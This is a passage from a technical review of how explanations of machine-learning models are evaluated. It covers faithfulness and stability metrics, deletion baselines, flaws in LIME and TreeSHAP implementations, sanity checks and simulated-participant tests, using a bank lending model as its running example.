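The two infidelity tests use the same formula but rank the methods in opposite orders, even though the model is completely known and nobody has made a mistake. The tests differ only in which deletions the researcher chose, so we can't say which explanation is more faithful until someone specifies what the scores are supposed to predict.

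Tests that use only the order of the features can't distinguish the two methods, because both rank feature *a* first. Correlation doesn't help either, because with only two features it is almost always 1 or −1.

The stability ratio is the distance the explanation moves divided by the distance the input moves. Moving b from 1 to 1.1 changes the gradient explanation to (3.1, 1.1) and the Shapley explanation to (2.55, 0.55), which gives ratios of 1.41 and 0.71. Moving a by the same amount gives much larger ratios, so testing only b would underestimate the instability of both methods. The blank explanation scores best on stability and sparsity even though it is useless.

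### What goes wrong when features are deleted

Most faithfulness tests delete features, but the model still needs a value for every feature. If the team sets an applicant's age to zero, the record describes a newborn with twelve years of employment. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. A large drop in the score could mean that age mattered or only that the record was unrealistic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two remedies. Researchers can use another model to fill in realistic values, but then they have to validate that model too. Or they can delete the top-ranked features from all the training data, train a new model and compare its loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting random features. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different model from the one the bank uses.

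Results also depend on the baseline. In the worked example, suppose the average value of b is 1 and the team replaces b with that average instead of 0. Deleting b now changes nothing, so gradient times input would fail a test of single deletions for giving b any credit.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier, using over 2,000 images and a range of baselines, including black pixels, average colours, random noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods changed a lot from one baseline to another, so a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the baseline that suits it. They also proved that the best method depends on the baseline even for linear models. If the researcher deletes a feature by setting it to zero, the output changes by the feature's weight times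 its value, and gradient times input gives the best possible order. If the researcher adds random noise to the feature instead, the change in output no longer depends on the feature's value, and the plain gradient is best.

The insertion test's rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images very unlike real ones, probably because the test starts from an image that is nothing but baseline. The methods that score best are those that make the image resemble a real one fastest. None of the existing baselines they tried both removed information well and kept the images realistic. They propose computing a separate baseline for each model, which improved the trade-off.

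Baer and colleagues cite evidence that deletion tests can also give different results for different predicted classes. This could happen at the bank if the baseline is the average applicant, whom the model would approve. Replacing a refused applicant's features with averages soon turns the refusal into an approval, so nearly any explanation of a refusal scores well. An approved applicant stays approved after the same replacements, so even a correct explanation scores badly. If the team averaged the scores of the two groups, the result would depend mostly on how many refusals were in the sample.

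Redundant features cause the opposite error. If the model can get the same information from either the number of loans or the total debt, deleting one of them may not change the output. The explainer then looks wrong for naming a feature that the model does use.

### When metrics disagree

The disagreement in the worked example also arises with measures other than infidelity. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features and an output of 20, in which deleting the features individually lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations, and a different one scored best on each of three measures. The first explanation, which lists exactly those four numbers, has a perfect infidelity of zero but comes last on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Its top two features produce an output of only 1 on their own, while the second explanation's top two produce 7. Deleting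 the first explanation's top two features lowers the output by 14, while deleting the third's top two lowers it by 19.

A constructed model shows that this can happen but not how often, so researchers have compared metrics on real models. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) evaluated attribution methods with the same faithfulness metrics across images, texts and several kinds of neural network. According to Liedeker and colleagues, the benchmark showed that widely used metrics often correlate only weakly and can rank the methods in contradictory ways. Sarpong and Commey describe an earlier study in which the method that one metric ranked highest was often the one another ranked lowest.

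More recent evidence shows more agreement among metrics. *DocXEval* (2026) compared metrics on models that read documents containing both text and images. Five of the faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated moderately with them, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others. Those two also did not reliably separate the explainers, so at least part of the disagreement may be noise.

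Agreement between metrics is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the metrics that agreed delete features and observe the output, so they can share the same faults. A metric can also resemble the explainer it scores, as a deletion test resembles LIME. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that such tests may measure little more than the similarity between the two procedures, and notes that M4 acknowledges this possible bias for LIME.

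Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single metric is the correct one, because an explanation has no single definite meaning. A list of three features might mean that the output depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. When the bank's metrics disagree, the team has to decide how its officers will interpret the list, and then choose the test that fits. If officers will ask whether a refusal depended on the features shown, comprehensiveness is the natural test. If they will read "−8" as the number of points that the loans took off the applicant's score, the team needs something like infidelity, with deletions that resemble the changes officers have in mind.

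This approach seems right, and it is better than averaging several metrics and hoping that the errors cancel, but it doesn't settle every choice. Two officers could read the same chart differently. Even if the team knows what the chart means, it must still decide whether to delete features by substituting the average applicant's values or those of a typical approved applicant.

### Testing the metrics

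A metric may also be bad at measuring what it is meant to measure. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, which tests metrics by making two kinds of change to the model or the input. The first kind is so small that it shouldn't matter, so a metric is too noisy if its scores change much. The second is disruptive enough to change what the model does, and a metric whose scores don't then change clearly isn't responding to the model.

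Diagnosticity measures how often a faithfulness metric gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations. Researchers test the metric on pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful. Guessing would be right half the time. The less faithful explanation can be a random one, but this makes the test easy. A metric could score well above chance on such pairs and still be useless for choosing between LIME and SHAP, whose explanations are both much better than random.

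The bank wouldn't have to program any of this itself. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes Quantus as one of the most comprehensive toolkits, with over 30 metrics. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applied one of them, faithfulness estimate, to the kind of data that banks hold. This metric compares the attributions with the changes in output when the researcher perturbs the features, and its scores range from −1 to 1.

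*OpenXAI* (2022) provides ready-made comparisons. It includes logistic regression models, so explanations can be checked against a known answer, and it also scores random explanations for comparison. In its own benchmark, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME did best on average in faithfulness tests that perturbed the top-ranked features. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, tended to be the most stable. A bank that considered only one of these properties would have chosen a different method depending on which one it was.

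Toolkits make it easy to compute a metric without thinking about its settings, but a team that accepts a default, such as a baseline of zero, is still choosing that setting.

### Newer kinds of explainer

Researchers use similar tests on explainers for language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features, which researchers describe in words ("mentions of debt", say). To test the reconstruction, they put the rewritten activity back into the language model and measure how much worse its predictions become. To test a description, they can check how well someone who has read it predicts which new texts will activate the feature. They can also switch the feature off and see whether the output changes in line with the description. It helps to keep these tests separate, because an autoencoder could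 reconstruct the activity well using features that researchers have labelled wrongly. Switching a feature off can also mislead, because it may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Language models can also explain their answers by writing out their reasoning. Researchers can test such an explanation by planting a hint in the question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the explanation has left out something that mattered. It is harder to check whether the test itself works, since nobody has the true reasoning to compare with. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) addresses this by editing the language model to control what it relies on. The researchers then know which of two written explanations is more faithful, so they can measure diagnosticity for this kind of explanation as well.

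Readers may not be able to tell from a written explanation that it is unfaithful to the model it describes. The clearest recent example is in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), which tested language-model explainers on 41 scenarios from a benchmark based on the computer game Crafter. An evaluator used each explanation to predict what the explained model would do in unseen situations. On "why" questions, one existing approach scored 0.08 out of 1 for faithfulness, but 0.99 for fluency and 1.00 for relevance to the question.

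The faithfulness score is the share of predictions drawn from an explanation that come true, so an explanation that makes a few safe statements can beat one that attempts more. The researchers therefore also report how informative each explanation was. The score of 0.08 means that almost none of the predictions were right, regardless of how much the explanation said.

### What a property report should contain

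Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and the exact output explained, how the study defines and groups features, the baseline, the deletion method, the sampling design, and the explainer's mathematical guarantees. It also covers the random seeds and uncertainty, a check that the explanation depends on the model, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known faults that apply.

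They illustrate it with a credit-risk model much like the bank's. Their sample report lists 14 features, a baseline of 1,000 past cases, and a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated (0.71). It gives an infidelity of 0.012 under random noise of a stated size.

An infidelity of 0.012 is hard to interpret on its own. A blank explanation predicts no change in the output, so its infidelity is the average squared change. If the noise typically moved the predicted probability of default by 0.11, a blank explanation would also score about 0.012. The report needs a control, and the easiest is to run the same test on random attributions.

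The same control would help readers interpret the faithfulness score in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026). The score is the share of cases in which perturbing the top-ranked feature changes the prediction more than perturbing the bottom-ranked one. Random attributions would score about 50%, so a score of 60% would be only about 10 percentage points above chance.

The bank's team could run such a control on its own archive. It might take 500 past applications, delete the three features that each package ranks highest, and record the average fall in the model's probability for its original decision. It should do this separately for approvals and refusals, with at least two baselines, and repeat it with three features chosen at random. If deleting one package's top three features lowers the probability of refusal by 14 percentage points, and deleting three random features lowers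 it by 12, most of the effect comes from deleting features at all, whatever their rank.

To see how much the result depends on which applications it picked, the team can draw 500 applications from its sample with replacement, recompute the result, and repeat this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval. The team should calculate this interval for the difference between two packages, because they explain the same applications and will tend to do badly on the same ones. For explainers that rely on random sampling, such as LIME, the team should also rerun the explanations with different seeds. If the interval for the difference includes zero, or if the better package changes with the baseline, the team doesn't yet have grounds to drop either package based on faithfulness.

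## Finding gaps between what a method promises and what its software delivers

The bank's team can tell from a poor faithfulness score that a package has a problem, but not where the problem is. The capability gap may be between the method's theory and its implementation, which a programmer can often fix, or between the task and the explainer, in which case the team usually needs to change one of them.

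LIME is the best case to study because researchers have published the method, a completed fact sheet and a mathematical analysis of the default code.

### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a single output by fitting a simple model g that imitates the real model f near that input:

explanation = the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

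L is g's error in imitating f on altered copies of the input, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the input, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. The formula doesn't specify how to alter the input, how many copies to make or how quickly the weights fall as copies become less like the input, so the software sets these. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what the software's default settings do to tables like the bank's.

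The software first builds an interpretable representation, a version of the input in terms that people can read. For text, this is a list of words marked present or absent, and for images it is a set of patches. For tables, the software cuts each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of past applicants, so an officer might read "income between £50,000 and £75,000". All applicants in the same set of bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model scores them differently.

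Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, for a linear model, LIME's attribution for income is the model's weight for income times the mean income in the applicant's bin minus the average of the other bins' means. SHAP's attribution would be the same weight times the applicant's income minus the mean income. If past incomes were spread evenly from zero to £100,000 and the model added one point per £10,000, SHAP would attribute one point to income for every £10,000 the applicant earned above £50,000, and minus one point for every £10,000 below it.

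| Applicant's income | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| £39,000 | −1.7 | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| £49,000 | −1.7 | 0 | −0.1 |
| £51,000 | +1.7 | 0 | +0.1 |
| £61,000 | +1.7 | +2.5 | +1.1 |

The model's scores for the applicants earning £49,000 and £51,000 differ by only 0.2 points. With four bins, LIME shows income counting against one applicant and equally strongly in favour of the other, but with five bins, income seems to matter for neither. In an experiment on a linear model with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg found that switching from four bins to five pushed every attribution close to zero.

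The software next makes altered copies of the applicant's record, 5,000 by default, by picking a bin at random for each feature. With ten features, a typical copy shares only two or three bins with the applicant, and the chance of sharing all ten is about one in a million. LIME is meant to describe the model's behaviour near one input, but Sokol and Flach report in their fact sheet that discretising before sampling produces something closer to a global sample. The software also picks each bin independently, so about one copy in sixteen combines the lowest quarter of incomes with the highest quarter of debts, however rare such applicants are.

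The bank's model can't score a bin, so the software turns each bin back into a number by drawing one at random from within it. The fact sheet lists this as an extra source of randomness. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, identified it as the unexplained randomness that earlier researchers had reported. They propose sampling actual incomes first and sorting them into bins afterwards. The sampler then has to stay close to the applicant but still find records with different model outputs. Text and images don't have this problem, because switching off a word or patch changes the input in only one way.

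The software then queries the model, which scores every copy. Ribeiro and colleagues' formula allows f to return a plain yes or no, but according to the fact sheet, the official software needs a classifier that gives probabilities. If the bank's model returned only "approve" or "refuse", the method would work in theory, but the software could not explain its decisions. Speed is less of a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, though explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

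Distance weighting is supposed to restore the locality that the sampling step loses. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default weight as

weight = exp(−k / 1.5d)

where d is the number of features and k is the number on which the copy and the applicant fall in different bins. A copy that shares no bins with the applicant has k = d and so still gets a weight of about 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy that shares them all. The fact sheet describes the weighting as a counterbalance to the global sample, but at the default setting it is a weak one.

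Making the weights fall off faster causes other problems. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that the simple model can degenerate when the weighting is too local. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the attributions then shrink to zero, and that some can change sign as they shrink. An officer could then see a feature count for or against an applicant depending on a setting that nobody at the bank chose.

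The last step fits a sparse linear model to the weighted copies and reports its coefficients. Different random copies give different coefficients, and the fact sheet notes that nobody had considered how many copies would guarantee a stable explanation.

Garreau and von Luxburg later proved a formula for how many copies are enough. For ten features, four bins and a model that outputs probabilities, it guarantees coefficients within 0.1 of their limit with 95% confidence only with more than 10²⁰ copies. This is a worst-case guarantee. With 5,000 copies, their average over 100 runs already matched the theory, so the bank would learn more by rerunning the explainer than by using the formula. More copies also wouldn't fix the problem with the binning, because the attributions in the table are the values LIME approaches as the number of copies grows.

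The same analysis found some good properties. For linear models, LIME's attributions are proportional to the model's weights, and features the model ignores get zero attribution, apart from sampling noise.

### What LIME doesn't offer

Even a perfect implementation of LIME would leave some needs unmet. According to the fact sheet, users can't personalise its explanations or question them. LIME also doesn't account for the order of events, the model's confidence or what the recipient already believes. Each explanation applies only to the input it explains.

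The most important omission for the bank is that LIME doesn't give the size of an effect in a form someone could act on. Suppose the chart shows "more than two open loans: −8". The −8 is the difference between having more than two loans and being in any other bin. An officer can't tell from it how much the score would rise if the applicant went from three loans to two.

Whether an omission is a gap depends on the task. A fixed chart may be enough for an officer who wants to know whether the model relied on something suspicious, but not for an applicant deciding which loan to repay. The team can find such gaps before running any code by writing down the questions that participants will answer and checking whether a correct explanation would contain the answers. If it wouldn't, the study will mostly measure how well participants guess.

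### Why LIME's early experiments missed the faults

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME far more thoroughly than most developers test an explainer. In three experiments without human participants, LIME recovered over 90% of the features that two transparent classifiers relied on, identified untrustworthy predictions better than the other methods tested, and helped a simulated user choose the better of two models.

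They also ran three studies with people. Online workers used the explanations to pick the better of two text classifiers, with 100 people in each condition. Other workers improved a classifier by removing words they thought irrelevant. In the best-known study, 27 graduate students looked at a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After they saw explanations, the number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. No control group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

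All six experiments used text or images, so none tested how LIME bins tabular data. None was designed to measure how much an explanation changes when someone reruns LIME. The results are good evidence that LIME can help with the tasks tested, but a bank couldn't infer from them that the version for tables is stable or local.

### Could a checklist have prevented them?

Sokol and Flach claim that a list of requirements could have avoided some of LIME's problems. The claim is most convincing for instability, because their list tells the assessor to run the explainer several times and measure the variance, which anyone could have done in 2016. But Ribeiro and colleagues had already considered the issue. They called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weighting, and left finding the right number of samples to future work. A developer could have copied that sentence into a fact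 sheet, so the list's entry on instability helps only if it requires a measurement.

The claim is weaker for locality. The completed sheet describes three ways to measure LIME's soundness (near the input, near the closest decision boundary and over the whole dataset) but gives no results for any of them. It also omits Garreau and von Luxburg's mathematical finding that changing the number of bins can erase an attribution.

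The sheet also seems to be wrong in saying that the software draws numbers uniformly from each bin. Both *bLIMEy* and Garreau and von Luxburg describe a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. The difference probably matters little in practice, but it suggests that even experts can misdescribe code they have studied, since Sokol and Flach also co-wrote *bLIMEy*.

A fault can also remain in the software after it is reported. Garreau and von Luxburg checked their account against the code as of April 2022, more than two years after the fact sheet appeared, and the default still binned the data before sampling. Researchers have mostly responded by writing new versions. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists more than 30, including one called s-LIME and another called S-LIME, so a supplier that tells the bank it uses "LIME" hasn't specified which explainer it means.

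Many users don't look for such faults. Of the 34 people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 47.1% had chosen their method partly for its popularity, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. A checklist would at least have made those people notice the omission. On this evidence, it could have helped people find LIME's instability earlier, but finding the other faults required reading code and doing mathematics.

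### Breaking the model on purpose

A team can detect some broken explainers without reading their code, by breaking the model and seeing whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. If an explanation stays the same in either test, it can't depend on what the model learned.

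When the researchers randomised the model's weights, plain gradients changed as they should, and so did GradCAM, which highlights the regions that affect the output. The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using the model.

The result for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers measured the change. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, but randomisation scrambled the signs of the attributions almost at once. A team should therefore run the test on the display that participants will see. If the display shows only the size of each attribution, these methods could look unaffected even when the model has been randomised.

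Later work has questioned how much the tests prove. Mucsányi and colleagues treat passing as a necessary condition that even the simplest explainer should meet, so a pass is only weak evidence of quality. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that the numerical measures sometimes detected a change when the heatmaps looked much the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that some of the failures may come from the image tasks Adebayo and colleagues chose, not from the methods. This is plausible for handwritten digits on a black background, since any method that multiplies by the input will show the digit.

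The tests are still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new image model and found that two similarity measures fell at different rates when the researchers randomised the same layer.

The bank could adapt the label test by shuffling the repayment labels among past borrowers, retraining its model and explaining the same applications again. If a package still gave the same reasons, the team could drop it without consulting loan officers.

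### Unit tests for explainers

Randomisation can show that an explainer's output doesn't depend on the model, but it can't identify specific errors in how the explainer represents the model. *XAI-Units* tests for such errors with handcrafted networks that each isolate one behaviour.

The tests showed that Captum, a popular library of explainers, did not implement DeepLIFT as published. DeepLIFT explains a prediction by comparing the input with a baseline. In one handmade network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. These features can't affect the final probabilities, so a correct explanation gives them no credit. Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on this test. The published method recommends explaining the raw scores and then normalising the attributions, but Captum normalised only when explaining the probabilities. When the researchers followed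 the published recommendation, the error fell to zero. On an ordinary trained network, the faulty code's error was only 0.002, so a team that tested only trained networks would probably have missed the fault.

Other tests expose weaknesses in the methods themselves. Gradient times input did badly when a feature's value of zero carried information, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. At the bank, this method would treat an applicant's zero missed payments as contributing nothing to the decision. None of the methods was fully accurate on features that cancel each other out, though Shapley value sampling came closest on the handmade networks. The researchers caution that performance on handmade networks may not carry over to real ones.

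*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) objects to this kind of testing in principle. It argues that explanations exist to give people accurate beliefs about an AI system, so any unit test of an explainer's component must be a user study. User studies are a fair standard for deciding whether an explanation works, but a study with loan officers would be a very inefficient way to find a misplaced normalisation step.

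### Different programs called SHAP

Software can also differ from what users expect when one name covers several algorithms. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is a popular way to compute SHAP values for models built from decision trees. When it treats a feature as unknown, it averages over the branches, weighting each by the number of training cases that went down it. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) notes that this implicitly assumes that the features used for splitting are independent of the rest.

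*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), by researchers at the US lender Discover Financial Services, presents two trees that compute the same function but get different feature rankings from TreeSHAP. To see how this can happen, suppose a model approves applicants only if they have both a high income and a clean payment record. Of 1,000 past applicants, 400 had both, 400 had neither, 100 had only a high income, and 100 had only a clean record. The table gives the attributions for an applicant who has both.

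| Calculation | Income | Payment record |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, tree that checks income first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| TreeSHAP, tree that checks payments first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal Shapley values, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Marginal Shapley values depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, so the order of the checks doesn't matter. Estimating them usually requires a background sample of past cases, and a small sample makes the estimates inaccurate. The choice of algorithm can have legal consequences because US lenders must tell declined applicants the main reasons for the decision. A bank comparing "SHAP" with "LIME" should therefore record which algorithm and background sample it used.

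### Screening heatmaps for clinical use

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) examined whether 16 heatmap methods met clinicians' needs on medical images that combine several types of scan. The researchers asked clinicians when they would look at a heatmap, and six answered. Five would do so when they doubted the AI's prediction, five would do so to verify its decisions, and none chose checking the model for bias. The 16 methods failed to show correctly how the model had reached its decision or how good that decision was, so they didn't serve the clinicians' main purposes.

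Jin, Li and colleagues (2023) set out this kind of screening as a series of steps in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*. A team first chooses a form of explanation that clinicians can understand and is relevant to their work. It then compares methods of producing that form by their truthfulness, their informative plausibility (whether an odd-looking explanation signals a bad prediction to the clinician) and their computing time. The researchers assessed 16 heatmap methods, which failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility, and judged them insufficient for clinical use.

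More recent evidence suggests that heatmaps may fail even at the first stage. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated heatmaps 2.73 on average for understandability, compared with 3.24 for no explanation and 3.67 for a box drawn around the relevant area. Forty-two percent strongly disagreed that heatmaps made diagnosis faster. These opinions don't measure diagnostic accuracy, but they suggest checking the form of an explanation with a few clinicians before spending months on its faithfulness.

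Clinical studies can be small too. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study in which 16 medical professionals assessed 18 X-ray cases. If the study had divided them among 16 heatmap methods, it would have had one doctor per method. It found that the traditional heatmap colours led to more accurate diagnoses, which no test of the underlying attributions would have predicted.

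### How an undetected gap spoils a user study

If the bank skips all these checks and finds that officers decide no better with a package than without it, benefit and harm could be cancelling out. Accurate explanations might have raised officers' accuracy by 10 percentage points, while inaccurate ones lowered it by 15. If the package was accurate on 60% of the applications, the average effect would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0.

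A smaller gap can hide a real benefit. If inaccurate explanations lowered accuracy by only 5 points, the average effect would be 4 points instead of 10. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the bank would need about six times as many officers to detect it. An unstable explainer also makes any effect harder to detect, because officers who see different explanations of the same application will disagree more.

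A null result is even less informative if the explainer fails a randomisation test. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such a method can't support tasks that require explanations faithful to the model, such as finding the model's errors. If officers fail to find errors with it, the bank learns nothing about whether they could find them with a faithful heatmap or chart.

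## Screening explanations with simulated participants

An explainer can pass every check described so far and still leave out information participants need, because researchers compute property scores without knowing what question participants will have to answer. To test whether the explanations contain that information, researchers can train a simulated participant, a model that does the study's task in a person's place. If a model trained on hundreds of examples can't answer the question from the explanations, people probably can't either.

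### A correct explanation that suggests the wrong answer

Suppose one feature in the bank's model is the credit an applicant already uses, x, measured in thousands of pounds. It adds 3x − x² points to the score, so a little borrowing helps and a lot of it hurts. For an applicant with x = 2 and a baseline of 0:

contribution = f(2) − f(0) = 2 − 0 = +2

slope = 3 − 2x = −1

SHAP reports a contribution of +2 for the applicant's credit, which is correct because she scores two points more than she would with no credit. But an officer who sees +2 and is asked whether more borrowing would raise her score will probably say yes, even though another £100 would lower it by 0.11 points.

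Faithfulness scores can rank the explanations wrongly here. If the team tests infidelity by deleting the feature, the SHAP value gets a perfect score of zero. Gradient times input gives −2 and has an error of 16 on the same test, even though its sign would lead the officer to the right answer. LIME also gives −1 if it fits a line to copies spread evenly around x = 2. Its default version for tabular data compares the applicant's bin with the other bins, so it may not give the slope.

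Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about attributions that are complete and linear. Attributions are complete if they add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and linear if the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. For reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, someone who uses such attributions to infer how the model behaves may do no better than random guessing. The theorem does not establish how often this happens. Bilodeau and colleagues add that once a team has defined the task, running the model many times can work better than a complex attribution. If officers mainly have what-if questions, the bank could give them a button that reruns the model on a changed record.

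### Building a simulated participant

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) developed a general way to run such tests in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They call the tests SimEvals and intend them for choosing what to show people in a later study.

The researcher first builds a set of observations, each containing exactly what a participant would see, and labels each one with the correct answer. In forward simulation, an observation is a record and its explanation, and the answer is the model's output. For a what-if question, the observation also includes the output, and the answer is whether the output would rise if one feature increased. Some questions concern the whole model, such as whether its training data contained an error. A single record provides little evidence about such questions, so each observation contains many records with their explanations.

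The researcher then trains an agent, in this case a small neural network, to predict the answers. This training corresponds to the practice round in a user study, but the agent needs no instructions for using the explanation. The researcher trains a separate agent on each kind of explanation and another without explanations.

Finally, the researcher compares the agents' accuracy on new observations. An agent that does much better with an explanation than without one must have found useful information in it. Chen and colleagues advise considering only statistically significant differences between agents, and not using an agent's accuracy to predict how well people will do.

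The observations need careful design because an agent will ignore the explanations if it can get the answer more easily another way. In the what-if task, an agent that saw many cases from one model could memorise where that model's output rises and falls. Chen and colleagues therefore trained 10,000 models on different curved functions and took one observation from each.

The bank could train an agent on its archive of past cases. The agent would see the applicant's record, the loan model's score and one package's explanation, then predict whether the model's recommendation turned out well, since the bank's officers need to notice when the model is wrong. But the archive shows repayment only for applicants who got a loan, so the agent couldn't learn to spot people the bank had wrongly refused.

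### How agents and people compared

Chen and colleagues ran SimEvals on three tasks. For forward simulation, they compared the agents with people in an earlier experiment. For the other two, they recruited 20 people per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

Two explainers in the table are new here. Anchors gives an if-then rule under which the model's output nearly always stays the same. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its explanation comes from the model itself.

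| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| What-if question | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Finding a data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

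In the what-if task, participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and had to say whether making it longer would raise the price. LIME was the only explanation that clearly helped either the agent or the people. In the third task, participants had to say whether a model had been trained on faulty data, in which missing ages had been replaced with the average age. SHAP and GAM helped with this task and LIME didn't, so the bank can't assume that the best package for one task will be best for another.

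Small differences between agents were less reliable. On what-if questions, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. The 95% interval for people with SHAP ran from about 35% to 48%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They may have read a positive score as "longer means more expensive", the same mistake the officer made. But people who saw no explanations in the data-error task also scored below 50%, so the questions themselves may be partly responsible.

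The pilot studies provide better evidence of this mistake. Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive importance score means a measurement contributes to a high price. That is true, but many participants took it as an instruction to answer that a longer item would cost more. The researchers then used a vaguer definition and let participants work out a strategy from the feedback. The agents could not have revealed this problem because they never read the instructions.

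The forward-simulation results are weaker evidence than they look. The human figures come from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which tested five explanation methods on 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. The students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test cases because an explanation can give away the answer.

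Chen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, received an explanation of the same case they had to predict. The LIME explanation even included its linear model's prediction, so an agent could get a nearly perfect score by copying it. The agent still reached 96.3% when given only the LIME weights, but its task was easier than the students'.

The human figures combine forward and counterfactual simulation tests on census records, where LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points (p = 0.014). On forward tests alone, with census records and film reviews combined, the gain was 5.7 points and not significant (p = 0.197). Of the 20 such comparisons in Hase and Bansal's two tables of results, two were significant at the 5% level, compared with the one that chance alone would produce on average.

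That leaves the two Mechanical Turk experiments as the main evidence for SimEvals. In both, people saw the same kind of observation as the agents, and the large gaps between agents also appeared between groups of people. This is encouraging, but these are only two successful predictions about which explanations would help, on tasks the researchers designed themselves.

### Where the agents can mislead

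Agents use whatever information helps them, but people may not notice it or know how to use it. Even when given LIME explanations for what-if questions, people averaged 69.4%, while the agent was almost perfect. People's scores varied widely, and Chen and colleagues think that many but not all of them learned how to use the explanation. A high agent score therefore shows only that the information needed to answer is available.

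A low score is a better reason to drop an explanation, but the agent may have caused it. With 16 training examples and LIME explanations, the neural network got 94.5% of the what-if questions right, while another common kind of model, built from decision trees, got 48%. With 64 examples, both scored above 98%. The bank should try a second kind of agent before it rejects a package.

An agent also can't tell whether an explanation is true. If a faulty package always listed age first for refusals and income first for approvals, regardless of what the model used, an agent would soon predict every decision correctly. Chen and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness and stability too, so simulated participants don't replace the property tests.

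### Simulating properties instead of packages

SimEvals can show that LIME beats SHAP on a task, but not which property of LIME made it better. Nofshin and colleagues therefore compared properties directly, in a framework they call XAIsim2real. They made four kinds of feature attribution. One was as faithful as possible, and the other three were as faithful as possible given that they also had to be sparse, stable or both.

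The simulated participant was a decision tree that applied at most two yes-or-no tests in a row, on the assumption that people wouldn't learn more complex rules in one session. It was trained on ten examples, with every number rounded to one significant figure. To predict an output from attributions, a person has to multiply each attribution by its feature's value and add up the results. One version of the tree received the full sum, and the other received a sum over only the two largest attributions, to imitate someone short of time or attention.

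The researchers combined three tasks, three artificial models and these two participants into 18 simulated experiments. Each task favoured different properties:

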